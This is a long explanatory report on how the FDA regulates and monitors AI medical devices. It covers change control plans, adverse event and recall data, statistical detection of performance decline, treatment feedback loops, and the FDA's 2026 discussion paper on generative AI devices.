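Here $\alpha_t$ is the chance of wrongly accepting update $t$ if it is bad, and $\alpha$ is the budget, set at 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back once the test falls outside the period. With ten updates in the period, each could have a 2% chance of error instead of 5%, which would reduce the chance of at least one bad approval from 40% to about 18%. The stricter tests would need about a third more patients. In another version of the policy, a maker could earn extra budget by proving that an update was a real improvement.

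Caution delays improvements, a drawback that the last column of the table partly hides. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 95%, but some reached it sooner. Averaged over the whole simulation, sensitivity was 92% when every update was approved and about 83% under the error budget. The delay would have hurt patients who came in while a better version was waiting for approval. Never updating was by far the worst choice in this simulation, which supports the case for change plans.

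The method is least reliable when the data drift, and makers may need it most then because drift is a main reason to update a model. Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that patients stayed the same. When they let the ranking of the versions change over time, the policy with the error budget accepted updates that looked better only temporarily, and it ended with a sensitivity of 63%. The original version would have had 77% if left unchanged. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for ways to control errors as the data shift.

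Feng and colleagues didn't think automatic rules could control errors indefinitely without slowing improvement too much. They suggested that experts might review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### Does the FDA's guidance prevent this?

Under the guidance, makers should compare each update with both the original device and the last modified version. If each comparison allows a loss of at most 2 points, a program that starts at 90% can't fall to 80% over several updates, because a second 2-point loss would leave it 4 points below the original.

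These tests can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose early updates raise a program's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, and each of the next five lowers it by 2 points. The program is back at 80%, but every update passed because none scored below the original or more than 2 points below the previous version.

Doctors who had grown used to the better version might by then rely on the device too much, although the maker could fairly reply that 80% was legally good enough for authorisation. The FDA recommends that the label state current performance, so an attentive hospital could notice the decline. Also comparing each update with the best earlier version would be a more dependable safeguard. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a statistical plan for each change, but its list of questions about statistics does not include an error budget for the whole series.

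### The similar problem with 510(k) clearances

Predicate creep along a chain of 510(k) clearances is a similar problem, and Price notes that it can occur even when one company gets successive versions of the same program cleared. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates of AI devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would add four or five clearances in a decade, whereas a program updated every three months under a change plan would go through 40 updates.

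In other respects the 510(k) chain is looser than a change plan, which applies to one product and sets numerical targets in advance. The chain can pass between companies and between kinds of technology. More than a third of the predicates in Almarie and colleagues' study did not use machine learning. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) questions why the FDA considers AI devices "substantially equivalent" to their predicates.

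Section 515C partly separates the changes made to one device from the clearance of later devices that are compared with it. If a predicate has a change plan, a new device must match the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. So if a program was cleared at 90% and fell to 86% under its plan, a competitor would have to compare its product with the 90% version.

But the maker may later file a new 510(k) for some other change. According to the guidance, the FDA will want to know the device's current performance but does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. If the FDA clears the modified program, the 86% version can become a predicate, and a loss that the plan allowed could become the starting point for other devices.

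### Could a change plan cover an adaptive model?

The guidance expressly covers automatic and even continuous updates to models, and it allows different hospitals to have different versions. It suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go and advises them to consult the FDA early. Price nevertheless describes this as only a theoretical possibility so far. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

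Whether a maker can test changes in advance depends largely on what the model can change. The adaptive alarm for low blood pressure described earlier adjusts its threshold every week. If the threshold can move only between two fixed values, the maker can test the alarm across the whole range before authorisation, and the FDA can judge the worst case. A neural network that adjusts millions of parameters can change in too many ways to test beforehand, so its maker would have to test each new version after it appeared.

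Those tests need fresh cases in which doctors have established the right answer. Establishing it might take days for sepsis and years for a slow-growing cancer, so a model that updated itself every night would usually change long before anyone could check it. Reusing old cases doesn't solve the problem, because a model repeatedly selected for its score on them can end up doing well on those cases but not on new patients.

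Testing errors are hard to avoid when a product has many versions. The product in the earlier example, which updated itself weekly in each of 200 hospitals, would have 10,400 versions a year. If a tenth of them were unacceptably worse and each of those had a 5% chance of passing its test, about 52 bad versions a year would reach patients. A change plan seems workable for a model that adapts slowly or within a narrow range. For one that learns freely and continuously, the maker would be promising tests it probably couldn't carry out.

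### What would a surveillance study be studying?

If the FDA issued a surveillance order for a device with a change plan, investigators could study either one version of the device or the procedure that produces new versions. Studying one version is simpler, but as the sepsis example showed, that version might be out of use long before the final report. A study of the procedure would stay relevant as long as the maker followed the same plan.

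Section 522 seems to allow the FDA to include an authorised change plan when it orders a study of a device. Under the guidance, the plan is a "technological characteristic" of the device, although section 522 predates change plans and doesn't mention them.

Such a study would need to ask about the updates rather than what share of sepsis patients the program catches. The FDA could ask how often an update made the program worse than the plan allowed, and how long the maker took to notice and restore the earlier version. The investigators would be counting updates as well as patients, and there may be few updates. If the sepsis program went through 12 updates during the study and none was bad, the true rate of bad updates could still be as high as 22%, using a 95% confidence limit. More patients would make the verdict on each update more reliable but would not increase the number of updates.

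Unlike the maker of an implant, a software maker could keep the original version running silently on the same patients and compare its alerts with those of the current one. The comparison wouldn't be perfect. If the current version prompted a nurse to give antibiotics at noon, nobody could tell whether the original's alert at three o'clock would have come too late. But investigators could still see where the versions disagreed, and they wouldn't have to use patients from an earlier year for comparison.

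If the study found one bad version, the maker could replace it within hours, but a bad procedure would be harder to deal with. The maker could voluntarily stop using the plan and submit a better one. If it refused, the FDA might struggle to withdraw a plan it had cleared as part of a 510(k), since it has no clear power to cancel the clearance itself.

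## How to tell whether a deployed system is getting worse

A maker can restore an earlier version of its software within hours, but only after someone notices that the current version is worse. The FDA relies first on adverse event reports, which are much better at revealing a pump that stops than a program that misses slightly more cases each month.

### What counts as a reportable problem

A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that one of its devices may have contributed to it. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. If the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it has five working days. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reportable problem can arise from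 poor design, a bad label or a user's mistake as well as from a broken part.

A missed diagnosis seldom leads to a report. Suppose a program fails to mark a small tumour on a chest scan, the radiologist misses it too, and another hospital finds the cancer a year later. The FDA will hear of it only if someone goes back to the first scan, sees that the program should have marked the tumour, and regards the miss as a malfunction. That last step is doubtful because, if the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, users should expect the program to miss one tumour in ten.

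A gradual decline is even harder to report, because no single patient's case reveals it. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since it allowed a 20% chance of that. If the program gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but the evidence is spread across 100 records, with no single event to report. Doctors may also ignore a program they find unhelpful, and nobody has to report that.

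### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues looked for MAUDE reports on 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Most concerned two products, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). The article's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its table the five largest product categories account for only 87%. By either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found reports on only 36 of 691 devices.

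The number of reports about a device is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The makers of the microbe instrument and the glucose meter may be more diligent about reporting. Some of the meter's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Two reports recorded the death of someone who used the meter, but neither gave a reason to blame the device. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

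Many reports also lack details an investigator needs. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. Location matters because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

Researchers who read 266 reports on machine learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021, attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people used it. Poor input data, such as faulty images, contributed to 82% of events. But problems with use harmed the patient in 10 of 18 cases, compared with 33 of 248 for problems with the device. In one of those 18 cases, a home heart monitor's result led its user to put off seeking emergency care. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise comparison, and a single mammography product accounted for 69% of the reports. Still, the reports suggest that a monitor who checks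 only the algorithm could miss some of the most harmful failures.

Reports can also arrive too late to be much use as a warning. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes an analysis by Alexander Everhart and colleagues of 4.4 million manufacturer reports on devices of all kinds, which the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It found that 71% arrived within 30 days. Another 13.5% were late, two-thirds of them by many months, and these included reports of 1,004 deaths. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were on time. Three manufacturers submitted more than half of the late reports.

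### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than a report, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

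Of the 182 recalls, 79 came within a year of clearance. This is the 43% that Price cites, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The figure is a share of recalls, and only about 3% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices may also be a little unfair, because many of the AI products were too new to have had a late recall.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

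In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for problems with the same devices, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by product and company name, which could have missed some, but it seems makers often discover faults by other means, such as their own testing or a customer's complaint.

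Makers recalled 12% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of the software-only products. Perhaps hardware has more ways to fail, or faults in pure software are less visible, or makers fix those faults in ordinary updates. Lee and colleagues could count such updates only if the company had labelled them as recalls.

### Watching inputs, outputs and performance

To find a gradual decline, someone has to examine many patients' data together while the device is in use. Few makers plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

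The quickest check is to look at the program's inputs. A hospital can compare its current patients with those in the program's original test data, or count how many laboratory results are missing, without waiting to learn who was ill. This might have given early warning of the decline in the sepsis and ward programs that Kopanitsa followed, which was associated with missing and late data. But inputs can change without making a program less accurate. If a hospital starts to see older patients, a program may read their scans just as well as before.

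A system's predictions can also become less accurate while its inputs stay nearly the same. If a hospital begins giving antibiotics earlier, fewer patients with a fever will develop sepsis, but the temperature readings that reach a sepsis prediction program might hardly change. Checking the inputs alone would not reveal the problem.

Outputs are almost as quick to check. A sudden rise in alerts, like the one Wong and colleagues found at the start of the pandemic, is a reason for a hospital to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the extra alerts are wrong. A program can also get worse while the number of alerts stays steady. For example, it could raise 50 alerts a day in both March and June, but for the wrong patients in June.

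Another approach is to assess each output as it appears. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitoring tool that shows a radiologist how much confidence to place in the main program's reading. The radiologist can then look again or ask a colleague. Some warnings will be wrong, and too many false warnings could tire the radiologist and reduce trust in the whole system. The confidence score is only an estimate, so it cannot replace finding out what the patient had.

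The only direct way to measure a system's performance is to compare its outputs with the correct answers, which can take a long time to arrive. A program that predicts 30-day survival needs at least 30 days of follow-up. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking such a program against five-day survival as an early warning. This works if whatever makes the program worse at predicting 30-day survival also makes it worse at predicting five-day survival, which is plausible but not certain.

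A hospital can't always find out whether a program read a scan correctly. If the program marks a suspicious area, the patient may have a biopsy, but a patient whose scan it marks as clear probably won't. The hospital then learns about most of the program's false alarms but few of its misses, so the program's sensitivity looks higher than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias. A hospital could reduce it by having a specialist re-examine a random sample of the clear scans, though this takes specialist time and won't catch anything the specialist also misses.

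### How many cases it takes to confirm a decline

Suppose a program used to catch 90% of cases and a hospital suspects that it now catches 85%. The hospital wants a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of confirming the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.90 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 252$$

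The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Only patients who have the disease count towards the 252, because sensitivity depends on them alone. A hospital may have to treat thousands of patients to find that many. Confirming a larger fall in sensitivity, to 80%, would take only about 70 cases.

| Confirmed cases per month | Time to confirm a fall to 85% | Time to confirm a fall to 80% |
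|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 25 months | 7 months |

For a small hospital, the test may take too long to be useful. If the maker retrains the program every three months, as in the earlier sepsis example, it will release eight new versions before a hospital with ten cases a month can confirm that the program has fallen to 85%.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests once. With a separate 5% test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. Factories met this problem long ago and developed control charts, which add up the evidence as it arrives and raise an alarm when the total crosses a limit. One common kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. For a program that should catch 90% of cases, a simple version is

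$$C(t) = \max_{\tau \le t} \sum_{i=\tau}^{t} (0.90 - y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the program caught case $i$ and 0 if it missed. Each catch lowers the sum by 0.1 and each miss raises it by 0.9. If the program catches 90% of cases, these changes cancel out on average. If it catches 85%, the sum grows by about 5 for every 100 cases. Because nobody knows when a decline began, the chart uses the largest of the sums calculated from every possible starting case $\tau$. The hospital sets the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period.

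Hospitals could get an answer sooner by combining their data. Twenty-five hospitals with ten cases a month each would have 250 cases in one month. This works well if the program has become worse everywhere, for instance after a bad update. But if it has fallen from 90% to 85% at only one of the 25, the combined figure drops to 89.8%, a change nobody would notice. A shared system therefore has to compare hospitals as well as pool their data, and the comparison again depends on how many cases each hospital has.

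### When treatment hides the right answer

When a program correctly warns that patients are at risk of a disease, doctors act on the warning and some of those patients never fall ill, which can also make the program look wrong in the records.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 would develop sepsis without treatment. The program flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 90 patients who would have stayed well. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents half of the 80 cases. The hospital then records 60 cases of sepsis, 40 among the flagged patients and 20 among those the program missed.

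| Measure | True figure | Figure from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases that the program flagged | 80% (80 of 100) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 47% (80 of 170) | 24% (40 of 170) |
| Share of unflagged patients without sepsis | 98% (810 of 830) | 98% (810 of 830) |

The program seems to have lost 13 points of sensitivity, although its predictions are as good as ever. More effective treatment would make the apparent loss larger. If treatment prevented 90% of the flagged cases instead of half, measured sensitivity would be 29%.

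A predictive model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model with an AUROC of 0.86. They altered the patient records to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients and preventing more of the bad outcomes. In the most extreme case, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, far worse than guessing. A hospital that took that figure at face value might abandon a program that was preventing a great deal of harm.

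The distortion can also conceal a decline. Suppose the sepsis program's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and nurses, tired of false alarms, stop acting on its alerts. Treatment no longer prevents any of the flagged cases, so the hospital now measures the true figure of 70%. It had previously measured 67%, so it would conclude that the program had improved.

Retraining the model on these records can make its predictions worse. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) warn in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that an updated model may underestimate the risk of patients whom the old model helped to protect. In the sepsis example, the updated model would learn from 40 patients who showed the signs of approaching sepsis but never developed it.

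Treatment makes a program's accuracy hard to check mainly when the program predicts something that has not happened yet, such as sepsis, a heart attack or a return to hospital, because treatment may prevent the event. This is a smaller problem for most AI devices on the market, which read images. If a program marks a tumour and a surgeon removes it, the laboratory can confirm that it was there.

### Corrections and their costs

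The most reliable remedy is to run the program on a random group of patients and hide its results from their doctors. The program then can't affect how these patients are treated, so their outcomes show how good its predictions are. This resembles the silent trial described earlier, except that doctors may by now rely on the alerts.

Withholding alerts to get that information will harm some patients. If the hospital in the example withheld alerts from 100 of its 1,000 patients, about ten would develop sepsis. The program would have flagged eight of them, and treatment would have prevented four of those cases. To collect 250 confirmed cases this way, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from 2,500 patients, about 100 of whom would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented.

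Chislett and colleagues discuss whether patients must give informed consent to having a program's results withheld, what doctors should tell them, and whether there is clinical equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Equipoise probably exists for many AI devices, because Lunde found that researchers had tested few of them on patient outcomes. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, it is hard to argue that patients without it are worse off. Withholding results becomes harder to defend once there is good evidence of benefit or, as Ansari and colleagues add, once a program is part of standard care.

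Hospitals can sometimes monitor a program without randomising patients' care. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to monitor a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Five of the researchers worked at the FDA's device centre, though the paper does not represent the agency's views. In their scenario, a doctor who sees the prediction either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The researchers simulated a sudden drop in the program's accuracy and measured how quickly each method raised an alarm, using either ordinary records or data in which chance helped determine who got an appointment.

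A method that ignored the effect of treatment was the quickest to raise an alarm in some simulations and among the slowest in others. For the methods that allowed for treatment, randomising sped up detection when the decline affected patients who got an appointment, because ordinary records contained fewer such patients, but slowed it when the decline affected patients who did not.

The best method checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, instead of tracking the program's average accuracy. It was about as fast with ordinary records as with randomised data, so in this case the hospital could have left treatment decisions to its doctors. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm might mean that the program has become worse or that it was never accurate for some small group.

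Using ordinary records also requires the unverifiable assumption that they include everything important that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nurses call a doctor because a patient "looks wrong", and nobody writes that down, the correction can fail. In *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, the workshop version of the work, Feng and colleagues accept that randomising removes such biases but warn that a hospital must weigh its ethics, feasibility and cost. The example in that version was nausea and vomiting after surgery, for which most people would probably accept random treatment more readily than for sepsis.

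Ansari and colleagues object that methods of this kind can signal a change but not estimate its size. They propose to estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back. In terms of the sepsis example, their formula is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases the program missed}}{\text{recorded cases} + \text{prevented cases}} = 1 - \frac{20}{60 + 40} = 80\%$$

This recovers the true figure only if the estimate of 40 prevented cases is right. With an estimate of 20 the formula gives 75%, and with 60 it gives 83%, so an error in the estimate could look just like the five-point decline the hospital is trying to detect. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, but the researchers had set the treatment's effectiveness themselves and so knew what it was. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas many sepsis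 programs recalculate the risk throughout a hospital stay.

A hospital could track patient outcomes, such as deaths from sepsis, instead of the software's predictions. This measures what people care about most, but it cannot show whether the software is responsible. Deaths might rise because winter illnesses are worse than usual, or fail to fall because staff distrust the alerts.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

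All these methods require information that no single party has. Hospitals know what happened to their patients, while the maker knows how the model works, which version each customer has and what changed in the last update. A hospital that discovers a problem may be unable to warn others because, as Price observes, health systems have no obvious way to share what they notice.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which measures and data people relied on, what prompted them to investigate further, how they balanced expert review against automated checks, and what barriers and incentives they had met. The agency stressed that it was not proposing any change in policy. If the 9% figure is anywhere near right, most of the market had yet to adopt such monitoring methods by the December deadline for responses.

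MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100 comments, which divided largely by who would have to do the work. Device makers opposed a general monitoring requirement. AdvaMed, one of their trade groups, argued that existing quality management rules provide strong mechanisms and that extra requirements could harm safety and innovation. It favoured an approach based on each device's risk.

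The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, suggested that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after release. It would reserve special measures for unusual cases, such as models that update themselves. This is the weakest of the industry's arguments. The four programs in Kopanitsa's study got worse even though nobody changed them. Almost every AI device on the US market is also locked, so exempting locked models would exempt nearly all of them.

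Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring but wanted the makers to do it. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require monitoring that ranged from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk, and to add AI-specific problems to adverse event reports. It pointed out that small and rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor AI themselves. These hospitals would also have the fewest cases to detect a decline from. The American College of Surgeons also thought that vendors, not surgeons, should be responsible for monitoring.

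Patients asked for more openness and for measures that reflect their own experience. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, wrote that patients experience a device's errors as extra appointments, unnecessary tests and confusion about why their treatment has changed. None of these would normally count as a serious injury, so a maker could comply fully with the reporting rules without mentioning them. Dan Noyes, who advises on AI in healthcare and has a chronic illness, wanted makers to tell patients when they update a model.

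The Paragon Health Institute, a health policy research group, published a more detailed plan the same month as the FDA's request. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that the FDA has limited authority to issue surveillance orders and lacks the resources to expand them much. They would concentrate on devices that could do significant harm and whose outputs are unpredictable, meaning that the same input can produce different results.

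Some of these devices would be retested periodically, often on the data from the maker's original FDA submission, and less frequently if the results remained stable. For devices whose outputs vary by design, hospitals' record systems would log errors and signs of decline during use. Hospitals would share summaries through a common registry, which could alert the FDA and the maker without revealing individual patients' records. Participation would be voluntary.

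Reusing the original test data costs little and would show whether a model that updates itself had become worse at its old task, but it would not detect drift in a locked model. A locked sepsis program that gives consistent outputs will score the same on its 2022 test data every year, even if hospitals have changed so much that it now misses half their cases. Coleman and Pencina allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, which would help, but their definition of unpredictability seems to exclude many locked models. The registry is the stronger part of the plan because it would let hospitals pool their cases and compare themselves with one another.

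The plan relies on makers and hospitals joining to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. That may persuade some of them, but a record of declining performance could also help a patient who sues, so a cautious company might prefer not to keep one. The plan doesn't settle who would pay, and lists the financial model among the next steps.

Makers should probably pay for the monitoring, at least for devices that could cause serious harm. They could include the cost in the price, so that a rural hospital would not need its own team of statisticians. Hospitals would still have to supply the outcomes, and makers could compensate them for the staff time. For class II devices, the FDA could require such monitoring through the special controls for a device type, instead of issuing a separate surveillance order for each product.

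But a maker has an interest in finding that its product works, and the analysis lets it choose among many assumptions. In the sepsis example, a company that assumed treatment had prevented 60 cases instead of 40 could report a sensitivity of 83% for a program that catches 80% of cases. Someone outside the company would need access to the same data to check.

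## Generative AI in medicine and the proposal to rely more on later monitoring

An investigator can check a sepsis alert by counting how many patients it flagged among those who developed sepsis. A generative device is harder to evaluate because patients can describe the same chest pain in many ways, in one message or over twenty, and a single reply can contain both sound and dangerous advice. If a patient asks again, the wording of the reply will probably change, and sometimes the advice will too.

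The maker of a generative AI device may not control the model inside it. Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general model that another company trains and often hosts. If that company updates the model, the medical product can change the same day without its maker doing anything. The product is then neither adaptive, since it has learned nothing in use, nor really locked, since its parameters changed without a release by its maker.

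### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised one. The nearest case is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route in December 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), its maker announced the clearance six months later and described the app as the first medical software to use patient-facing language models.

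A doctor sets each patient's insulin plan in UpDoc, and the patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If the FDA looks only at the part that sets the dose, the department and the company may both be right.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted usability studies and software documentation instead. The app has a change plan that lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

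This design limits the risk from the language model but doesn't remove it. If a patient says 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm will calculate from the wrong number. The public summary gives no rate for such errors.

Other companies are further from the market. The FDA has granted breakthrough designation, a status for promising new devices, to a few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many other companies are sticking to products the FDA doesn't regulate, such as administrative tools, until the agency makes clear what it wants.

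### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency says it is not proposing any change in policy or telling makers what evidence to submit. It also leaves aside whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

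Formal guidance could be years away, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, authorising the first change plans in 2020, before Congress gave them a legal basis.

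In the paper, risk depends on what the software does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software can give information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, gives some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection would rank below software that ordered clot-dissolving drugs on its own for a stroke.

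A maker can't lower a device's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly tells the patient what to do. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into directing treatment. It would also count excessive caution as a harm, such as sending every patient to the emergency department.

Makers can't yet tell from the grid what they would have to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not linked positions on the grid to particular amounts of testing or to device classes I, II and III. The agency also hasn't settled which generative tools are medical devices. That gap may matter more than the others, because many people already ask general chatbots about their health, and the FDA doesn't regulate them.

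### Testing modelled on the training of physicians

Generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the FDA suggests assessing them in a similar way to doctors. Medical schools use exams and supervised practice rather than testing students on every patient they might meet, and doctors face further checks later in their careers.

The exams would be benchmarks, sets of questions and cases that makers can run quickly without patients. The FDA lists ten abilities they might cover. Some are skills that medical students learn, such as asking the right follow-up questions or adjusting a dose for a patient's weight. Others are more specific to language models, such as staying in a medical role when a tester tries to trick the software into leaving it, or giving the same advice when a question is reworded. Makers would have to test the finished product, because a foundation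 model that does well by itself may do worse once a company adds its own instructions and documents.

The FDA would then want some clinical confirmation. The least demanding method is to run the software on real questions from past patients. A maker could also run it silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier devices would need more demanding methods. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with what a median clinician would do. It would let another language model grade the answers if that model met the same standards of independence as a human expert.

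The comparison with physicians has limits. Examiners can assume that a student who can manage a difficult case of pneumonia can also manage an easy one, but a language model's abilities can be much more uneven. A model may also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's own patients.

Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert who writes for the FDA Law Blog, explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that a maker normally writes down requirements for what its device must do and derives the pass mark from them. The FDA acknowledges that generative outputs vary, but doesn't discuss how a maker should write requirements for such outputs.

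### Weaker evidence before sale, stronger monitoring after it

The FDA writes that it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring after release.

Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards, which its representative proposed at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company with no revenue yet, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to the companies that would save money, but its argument has some force. For example, the sepsis and ward programs that Kopanitsa followed began to lose calibration within six months of validation.

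If regulators rely more on later monitoring and a device is dangerous, more patients will have used it by the time anyone finds out. The proposal also depends on makers doing the monitoring. A company has a strong reason to finish a trial when it needs the results to sell a product, but once the product is on sale, it has less to gain from a study and more to lose. The FDA's record with surveillance orders is discouraging because makers have finished few of the studies it ordered.

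Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept the trade in practice. Guidance already allows the agency to authorise some devices while questions about effectiveness remain, and to rely on later data to answer them. In Lenz's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. That is one practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with the agency's decision to ask about the trade without proposing it.

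By contrast, an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) exempts selected digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from ordinary use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Giese (2026) writes in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that Limbic's public evidence includes prospective clinical testing and plans for changes to the foundation model. TEMPO goes further than the trade-off in the discussion paper because it requires no premarket authorisation, but it covers only the few products the FDA has chosen.

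### What each monitoring method would miss

The FDA suggests that makers could repeat their benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real use, and check for signs that performance is degrading.

In repeat benchmarking, the maker would periodically rerun the device's original tests to check whether it still met the thresholds required before sale. This is a good way to detect a change in the software. If an update to the foundation model made the device worse at calculating doses, its score might fall the next day.

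Like any test on old data, benchmark testing can miss a change in the world. If a new diabetes drug comes into wide use and no benchmark question mentions it, the device's score will stay the same even if its advice to people taking the drug is wrong. Questions from public benchmarks can also end up in a foundation model's training data, which may raise the score without improving the care patients receive.

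Independent clinicians would read a sample of the device's real inputs and outputs. As *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) argues, experts can notice subtle problems that automated scores have difficulty capturing. But a sample can easily miss rare errors.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and clinicians who never overlook such an answer read 200 random conversations a week. The chance that they see at least one dangerous answer in a given week is

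$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. They would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If the chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a week, it will have given about 750 dangerous answers by then. The clinicians could find the problem sooner by choosing more conversations about symptoms such as chest pain, provided they already knew where to look.

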